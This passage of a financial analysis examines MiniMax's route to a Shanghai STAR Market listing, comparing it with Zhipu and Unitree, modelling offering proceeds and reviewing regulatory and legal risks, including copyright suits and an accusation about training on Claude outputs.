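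Zhipu's business has changed even faster than MiniMax's. In the first half of 2026, its platform earned 825 million yuan, about 28 times as much as a year earlier, according to Securities Times' *智谱，约50亿美元融资落定* (2026). That was 86.5% of Zhipu's total revenue. The platform's gross margin rose from slightly below zero to 24.6%. By the end of August, customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, and Zhipu's average price had roughly doubled. MiniMax's usage also grew rapidly, but the company was earning much less per token.

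The improvement applies only to the platform. Zhipu's gross margin for the whole company was 41% in 2025 and must have fallen since, because the platform earned a 24.6% margin on 86.5% of revenue. Even if the rest of the business had no direct costs, the company's overall margin would be only about 35%. Like MiniMax, Zhipu has grown by selling more of a service that leaves it relatively little to spend on research.

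Zhipu's ARR also needs some caution. The company reported US$1.0 billion for early July, or about US$83 million a month, while its platform's sales averaged only about US$20 million a month in the first half. Both figures can be right if sales surged after Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. That model ranked second for front-end web development on Code Arena, a site that compares models in blind tests, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But one or two exceptional months are a weak basis for estimating a full year's sales.

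Investors prefer Zhipu to MiniMax. In late November Zhipu was worth more than four times as much, although its August ARR was only about twice as high. The gap has probably narrowed since, because MiniMax's shares rose by more than half between 27 November and 7 December.

### Why Zhipu's path is simpler

Zhipu's main advantage is that it is registered on the mainland, so it can apply under the STAR Market's ordinary standards. It already meets the fourth. At the late November share price, it was worth about 146 billion yuan, nearly 50 times that standard's minimum valuation, so even another severe fall in the price would not disqualify it.

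MiniMax has far less room above the 20 billion yuan minimum for red-chip companies, since it was worth about 34 billion on 27 November. It must also show that its technology is internationally leading, which a mainland company using the fourth standard does not have to do.

Zhipu's shares also fit the mainland system better than MiniMax's. They already have a par value in yuan, and Zhipu has no class of founders' shares with extra votes. It therefore avoids the conditions on unequal voting and the changes to the company's constitution that MiniMax may need.

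Even with these advantages, Zhipu may not be approved, because the exchange and the CSRC will still examine its losses, technology and legal compliance. Zhipu has also gone five months without announcing an application, so MiniMax's listing may be further away than passing the inspection suggests.

### Did MiniMax follow Zhipu?

Zhipu began preparing for a mainland listing 13 months before MiniMax. By 14 February, DoNews was reporting Zhipu's plan to sell shares in Shanghai. MiniMax's managers almost certainly knew about this and would have been sensible to learn from it.

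However, the order of events does not prove imitation, because either company can look like the follower depending on which step is counted. RTHK wrote on 2 June that Zhipu's plan "follows similar moves by its peers", because Zhipu's directors had voted three days after MiniMax signed with CITIC. The Hong Kong IPOs were a day apart, too close together for either to have been prepared in response to the other.

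Shared conditions better explain the timing. The CSRC had opened the fifth listing standard to AI companies in June 2025, the Shanghai exchange was approving large technology offerings in May 2026, and both companies' Hong Kong shares were trading at several times their issue price. Both companies also needed money for computing. The chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX, which had listed in Hong Kong on the same day as Zhipu, launched a HK$7.1 billion share sale on 9 July. Cao described raising more money so soon after listing as increasingly common among Chinese technology companies.

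The 21st Century Business Herald wrote that the June 2026 extension of the fifth standard looked like a route made for businesses that had already announced A+H plans or begun major fundraising. The dates support this interpretation, since Zhipu and MiniMax were both in tutoring before the exchange wrote its criteria for model developers.

Zhipu's example probably made a Shanghai listing seem more achievable to MiniMax, but there is little evidence that MiniMax would have decided against one without it. As a Cayman company, MiniMax also could not copy Zhipu's legal route.

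### Other developers preparing to list

ModelBest, another company with roots at Tsinghua, has also registered for tutoring, with CITIC as its sponsor. It makes small models that run directly on phones, cars and other devices, and raised more than 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 at a valuation above 20 billion yuan. Gasgoo's *ModelBest Sprints for STAR Market* (2026) reported in August that the company had not specified which mainland market it would join. DeepSeek has less need to hurry, because it confirmed in June that it had raised over 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, more than three times what Zhipu hopes to raise in Shanghai.

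## From application to first trading day: the steps that remain

The CSRC's Shanghai bureau, the Shanghai exchange and the CSRC itself can each still stop MiniMax's listing. MiniMax has not yet reached the acceptance inspection, which Zhipu reached in June. *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”；美图推出8款AI新品* (可, 2026) called this an important step for Zhipu but warned that the exchange's review and the CSRC's registration were still to come.

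| Step | Who decides | Usual time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance inspection | CSRC's Shanghai bureau | Up to 20 working days | CITIC can't correct faults within six months |
| Company approval | MiniMax's directors, then its shareholders | About three weeks for Zhipu | The directors never propose an offering |
| Application | Shanghai exchange | 5 working days to accept it | Missing papers or outdated accounts |
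| Written questions | The exchange's reviewers | First questions within 20 working days, then months of replies | MiniMax withdraws |
| Listing committee | A panel convened by the exchange | One meeting | The panel rejects the application or postpones its decision |
| Registration | CSRC | 20 working days, not counting further questions | The CSRC refuses |
| Pricing and trading | MiniMax, CITIC and investors | Two to seven weeks in recent cases | Too few bids, or MiniMax waits for a better price |

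### Approval inside the company

MiniMax can seek approval from its directors and shareholders before, during or after the inspection. Zhipu's directors voted 16 days before its inspection began, and its shareholders voted during it.

Yan Junjie's voting control makes shareholder approval almost certain for any offering he supports, but not for a change to the company's constitution. MiniMax would not need to increase its authorised share capital, the maximum number of shares it may issue. According to its October return, it could issue another 122 million Class A shares. After reserving 19.4 million for the convertible bond and 15.3 million for staff, it would have about 87 million left, more than twice the number in a 10% offering.

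### The exchange, its committee and the CSRC

A company applies with a prospectus, which the exchange publishes when it accepts the application. The accounts in a prospectus are normally valid for six months after the period they cover, and the company can request up to three more. MiniMax's accounts to June 2026 would therefore expire at the end of December. EY reviewed those accounts but did not audit them, so an application in early 2027 would probably need newly audited figures to September or December.

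The exchange's reviewers then send written questions, which the company, its sponsor, its lawyers and its accountants must answer. The exchange and the CSRC together have three months to finish their review, excluding any on-site inspections and the company's time to reply, which can add another three months. Since 2024 the CSRC has aimed for at least a third of applicants to face an on-site inspection or similar check.

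Formal rejections are rare. More often, an application fails because the company can't answer reviewers' questions and withdraws, after which the exchange ends the review. In the weeks of 1–7 June and 15–21 June 2026, listing committees approved three companies and the exchanges ended three reviews, according to Yicai's weekly counts for the three mainland exchanges.

If the application passes the questioning stage, the listing committee meets and can approve it, reject it or postpone its decision. Under the Shanghai Stock Exchange's 2020 review rules, which cover red-chip companies, the exchange sends an application to the CSRC only if it finds that the company meets the conditions for issuing shares, listing and disclosure. Otherwise it ends the review, and the company must usually wait six months before applying again.

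The CSRC has more discretion over MiniMax than over a mainland company because it selects which companies can join the red-chip scheme. By registering a company, the CSRC does not endorse its profitability or its value as an investment. Registration lasts a year, so MiniMax could wait several months for its share price to recover before selling shares.

### How long Unitree took

The robot maker Unitree offers the best recent timetable. CITIC was its sponsor too, and its founder also has shares with ten votes each.

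| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange accepts the application | 20 March | 0 |
| The listing committee approves it | 1 June | 73 |
| The exchange sends it to the CSRC | 2 June | 74 |
| The CSRC registers the offering | 2 July | 104 |
| Trading begins | 19 August | 152 |

CNFOL called Unitree's 104 days to registration the fastest review since the STAR Market introduced confidential pre-review. If Unitree used pre-review, the exchange began work before 20 March and the full process took longer than the table shows.

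Unitree was also easier to approve. It made a profit of 591 million yuan in 2025, excluding one-off items, and is registered on the mainland. SMIC was faster in 2020, but it had unusually strong political support. Unitree's pace is therefore a reasonable best case for MiniMax.

At that pace, the exchange would have to accept MiniMax's application by mid-February 2027 for the company to list before its convertible bond falls due, probably in mid-July. That would leave MiniMax about ten weeks to finish tutoring, pass the inspection, get its accounts audited and approve an offering, which is possible but very tight.

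### How MiniMax would price its yuan shares

After registration, CITIC would invite fund managers, insurers and other institutions to bid for shares, each naming a price and a quantity. MiniMax and CITIC would discard the highest bids and use the rest to set a single issue price. Individuals would then apply at that price, and a lottery would allocate the shares if they applied for more than were available.

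The bids can change how much a company raises. Unitree planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan but raised 6.1 billion by selling a tenth of its enlarged share capital at 150.80 yuan a share. According to 金融界's *宇树科技上市首日收涨460%* (2026), 9.78 million accounts applied in the public lottery and 0.018% of applications succeeded, the lowest rate in the STAR Market's history.

Unlike Unitree's bidders, MiniMax's would have the company's Hong Kong share price as a guide. That price sets no legal minimum or maximum, but an institution that can buy in Hong Kong through Stock Connect has little reason to pay much more in Shanghai unless it expects other mainland investors to pay even more.

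Mainland shares often trade at a higher price than the same company's Hong Kong shares. Lei Diwang's June estimate of the usual premium, 30% to 40%, is rough but useful. Analysts commonly track the average with the Hang Seng Stock Connect China AH Premium Index, on which 100 means equal prices and 130 means that mainland shares cost 30% more. The average is a poor forecast for any one company. SMIC's mainland shares reached a far larger premium, while the battery maker CATL traded higher in Hong Kong than on the mainland after listing there in 2025.

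Mainland shares tend to cost more than Hong Kong shares because China limits how much money its residents can invest abroad. They compete to buy shares in fewer companies, especially in AI, while Hong Kong's international investors can buy American AI companies instead. Individuals also do much of the trading on the mainland, and many will pay high prices for fashionable technology shares.

Traders can't easily close such a gap because a share bought in Hong Kong can't be delivered to a buyer in Shanghai. Suppose MiniMax's shares cost HK$97.40 in Hong Kong and the equivalent of HK$126.62 in Shanghai. If the shares were interchangeable, a trader could buy the first, sell the second and keep HK$29.22. Because they aren't, the trader would have to borrow a Shanghai share, sell it and wait for the prices to meet. Mainland rules and a shortage of shares to borrow make that difficult, and the prices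 don't have to meet by any particular date. The gap could widen and leave the trader with a loss.

Unitree seems to support the bankers' claim that mainland investors value technology companies more highly. Its issue price valued it at 35.9 times its 2025 revenue, against an average of 4.9 times for the Hong Kong-listed robot makers UBTech and Dobot, according to 董's *宇树科技上市首日高开630%，中一签赚近50w，市值超4400亿*. But Unitree was growing fast and making money, so a mainland premium can't explain the whole difference.

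MiniMax already has a higher valuation than Unitree had at its issue price. Even at HK$97.40 a share, MiniMax was worth about 55 times its 2025 revenue. Its revenue has grown quickly since, but mainland institutions could still decide not to pay more than the Hong Kong price.

MiniMax would receive no cash if its shares rose above the issue price after trading began. Xinhua reported that Unitree's shares closed their first day at 845 yuan, 5.6 times the issue price. Buyers in the offering gained about 28 billion yuan on paper, more than four times what the company raised. Investors could trade only 7.44% of Unitree's shares at first. The STAR Market has no daily price limits for a new share's first five trading days, and limits moves to 20% a day after that. MiniMax's history in Hong Kong is a reason for caution about prices set by trading in so few shares.

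### What a 10% offering would raise

MiniMax has 352,480,183 shares. For new shares to make up 10% of the enlarged total, it would have to issue one new share for every nine existing ones. That is about 39.2 million new shares, for a total of about 391.6 million.

| Hong Kong share price | Raised at the same price | Raised at a 30% premium |
|---|---|---|
| HK$840 (29 May) | HK$32.9 billion | HK$42.8 billion |
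| HK$175.20 (7 December) | HK$6.9 billion | HK$8.9 billion |
| HK$97.40 (23 November) | HK$3.8 billion | HK$5.0 billion |

The same offering would have raised more than eight times as much at the May price as at the November price. Even at a 30% premium to HK$97.40, it would not raise enough to cover the HK$6.68 billion that MiniMax may owe its bondholders.

Whatever the price of the new shares, a shareholder with 1% of MiniMax would have 0.9% afterwards, and Yan's stake would also fall by a tenth. Their holdings wouldn't necessarily lose value, because the company would have the new money too. At HK$97.40 a share, MiniMax is worth HK$34.3 billion. If it sold the new shares at that price, it would be worth HK$38.1 billion, including the cash, and the existing shareholders' 90% would still be worth HK$34.3 billion.

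Existing shareholders would gain if mainland investors paid a premium. A 30% premium would raise the value per share by about 3%, to HK$100.32. If MiniMax had to sell at a 20% discount, the value would fall by about 2%, to HK$95.45. These figures exclude fees and hold only if investors value each dollar of new cash at a dollar. They may value it at less if they expect MiniMax to spend it badly.

Minimum-size rules are unlikely to constrain the offering. The STAR Market ordinarily requires the public to hold at least 25% of a company, or 10% if its share capital exceeds 400 million yuan. When applying this threshold to red-chip companies, the exchange counts shares instead of their par value. Unitree had about 404 million shares after its offering and sold exactly 10% of them.

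MiniMax would have just under 400 million shares after a 10% offering, so at least 25% of its shares would have to be publicly held. It would meet this requirement easily because its publicly held Hong Kong shares count towards the 25%. Zhipu's plan to sell as little as 2% of its enlarged capital shows that a company already listed in Hong Kong can make a small offering in Shanghai.

### What the exchange is likely to ask

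证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) described profits as a distant prospect for the whole industry. The exchange won't expect MiniMax to stop losing money soon, but it will probably ask when the company could break even and at what revenue and gross margin. It will also want to know why the margin fell in early 2026.

About 60% of MiniMax's revenue comes from outside the mainland, much of it in small payments from individuals. CITIC has to confirm that these customers exist and that their payments match the accounts. CSRC guidance calls for a special check of the computer systems that record revenue at companies that earn more than 30% of it online. The exchange will also want to know how MiniMax moves data across borders and what it would lose if another country withdrew one of its apps.

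**Technology and chips.** In June, a commentary on TMTPost predicted that reviewers would ask whether MiniMax's core technology had clean origins, how it related to foreign open-source models, and how the company would secure its computing power, which the writer thought came mainly from Nvidia chips. The chip question has been harder to answer since November, when the American rule on renting them abroad took effect.

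The exchange will look for evidence that MiniMax has corrected the governance weaknesses CITIC reported in October. Unequal voting should be a smaller problem, because regulators approved Unitree in July even though its founder controls about 65% of the votes with about 31% of the shares. Yan has a similar degree of control over MiniMax with a smaller stake.

### The legal disputes

The most concrete legal risk is the studios' case over Hailuo, filed in a federal court in California. The studios want damages and an order to stop the copying. They also object to MiniMax advertising the service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket".

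MiniMax still treated its intellectual property cases as unresolved in its August accounts, and no settlement or judgment is known.

American law allows damages of up to US$150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. If a court found that MiniMax had wilfully infringed 500 works and awarded the maximum for each, the company would owe US$75 million, about 6% of its cash and investments at the end of June. MiniMax could afford that, but an order restricting Hailuo in the United States, or more lawsuits from other copyright owners, could do more lasting damage to the business. The exchange is therefore likely to ask how MiniMax obtained its training data and how it now blocks protected characters, as well as how much it might have to pay.

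Anthropic is not known to have sued over its accusation about the use of Claude, so a court may never settle the matter. MiniMax does not appear to have answered the accusation in detail. Silence may be sensible if MiniMax fears a lawsuit, but the exchange can require a written answer and publish it.

MiniMax could best answer the accusation with records of how it trained its models, including the names of the "strong teacher models" behind some of M2's training data. If Claude was not among them, CITIC can say so in its opinion. If it was, MiniMax would have to explain how it got the data and whether its technology still counts as self-developed. The accusation is therefore more dangerous to the listing than the studios' lawsuit, though the lawsuit is more likely to cost MiniMax money directly.

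The withdrawal of Talkie and Dragos's report of leaking prompts raise more practical questions. MiniMax can answer them by showing that it has fixed the faults, ideally with an outside security test and evidence of better protection for children.

### Signs of progress or failure

Readers can follow the listing through the CSRC's tutoring website, the Shanghai exchange's page for the application, and MiniMax's announcements in Hong Kong.

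| Step | Sign that MiniMax has passed it | Sign of delay or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring and inspection | The CSRC's website changes the status to "acceptance inspection" (辅导验收) and later shows tutoring as complete | More quarterly reports with the same faults, or a withdrawn registration |
| Company approval | Hong Kong announcements give an offering size and the result of a shareholder vote | No vote, or a new vote to extend an old approval |
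| Application | The exchange marks it "accepted" (已受理) and publishes a prospectus | No application within 12 months of the completion letter |
| Written questions | The exchange publishes MiniMax's answers | "Suspended" (中止) or "terminated" (终止) |
| Listing committee | The exchange announces approval, then "submitted for registration" (提交注册) | A postponed decision or a rejection |
| Registration | The CSRC publishes its consent, and the exchange shows "registration effective" (注册生效) | Further questions or a refusal |
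| Pricing and trading | MiniMax announces a price and a first trading day | No sale within a year of registration |

A "suspended" status is often harmless, because the exchange also uses it when a company's accounts go out of date, and the review resumes once the company supplies new ones. A "terminated" status means the application has ended, either because the company withdrew it or because the exchange rejected it.

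Official records are more reliable than press reports, as the false story about Zhipu's withdrawal showed, but they can lag by a few days. The exchange changed Unitree's status on 6 July, four days after the CSRC consented. Confidential pre-review can also hide progress for months between the end of tutoring and a published application.

If MiniMax abandons the plan, that may be less obvious than an approval would be. CITIC would have to withdraw the registration if MiniMax ended the tutoring agreement, but MiniMax could also stay in tutoring indefinitely while CITIC kept filing reports. If CITIC again describes the inspection in its January report as something to prepare for, a listing before the bond falls due will be very unlikely.
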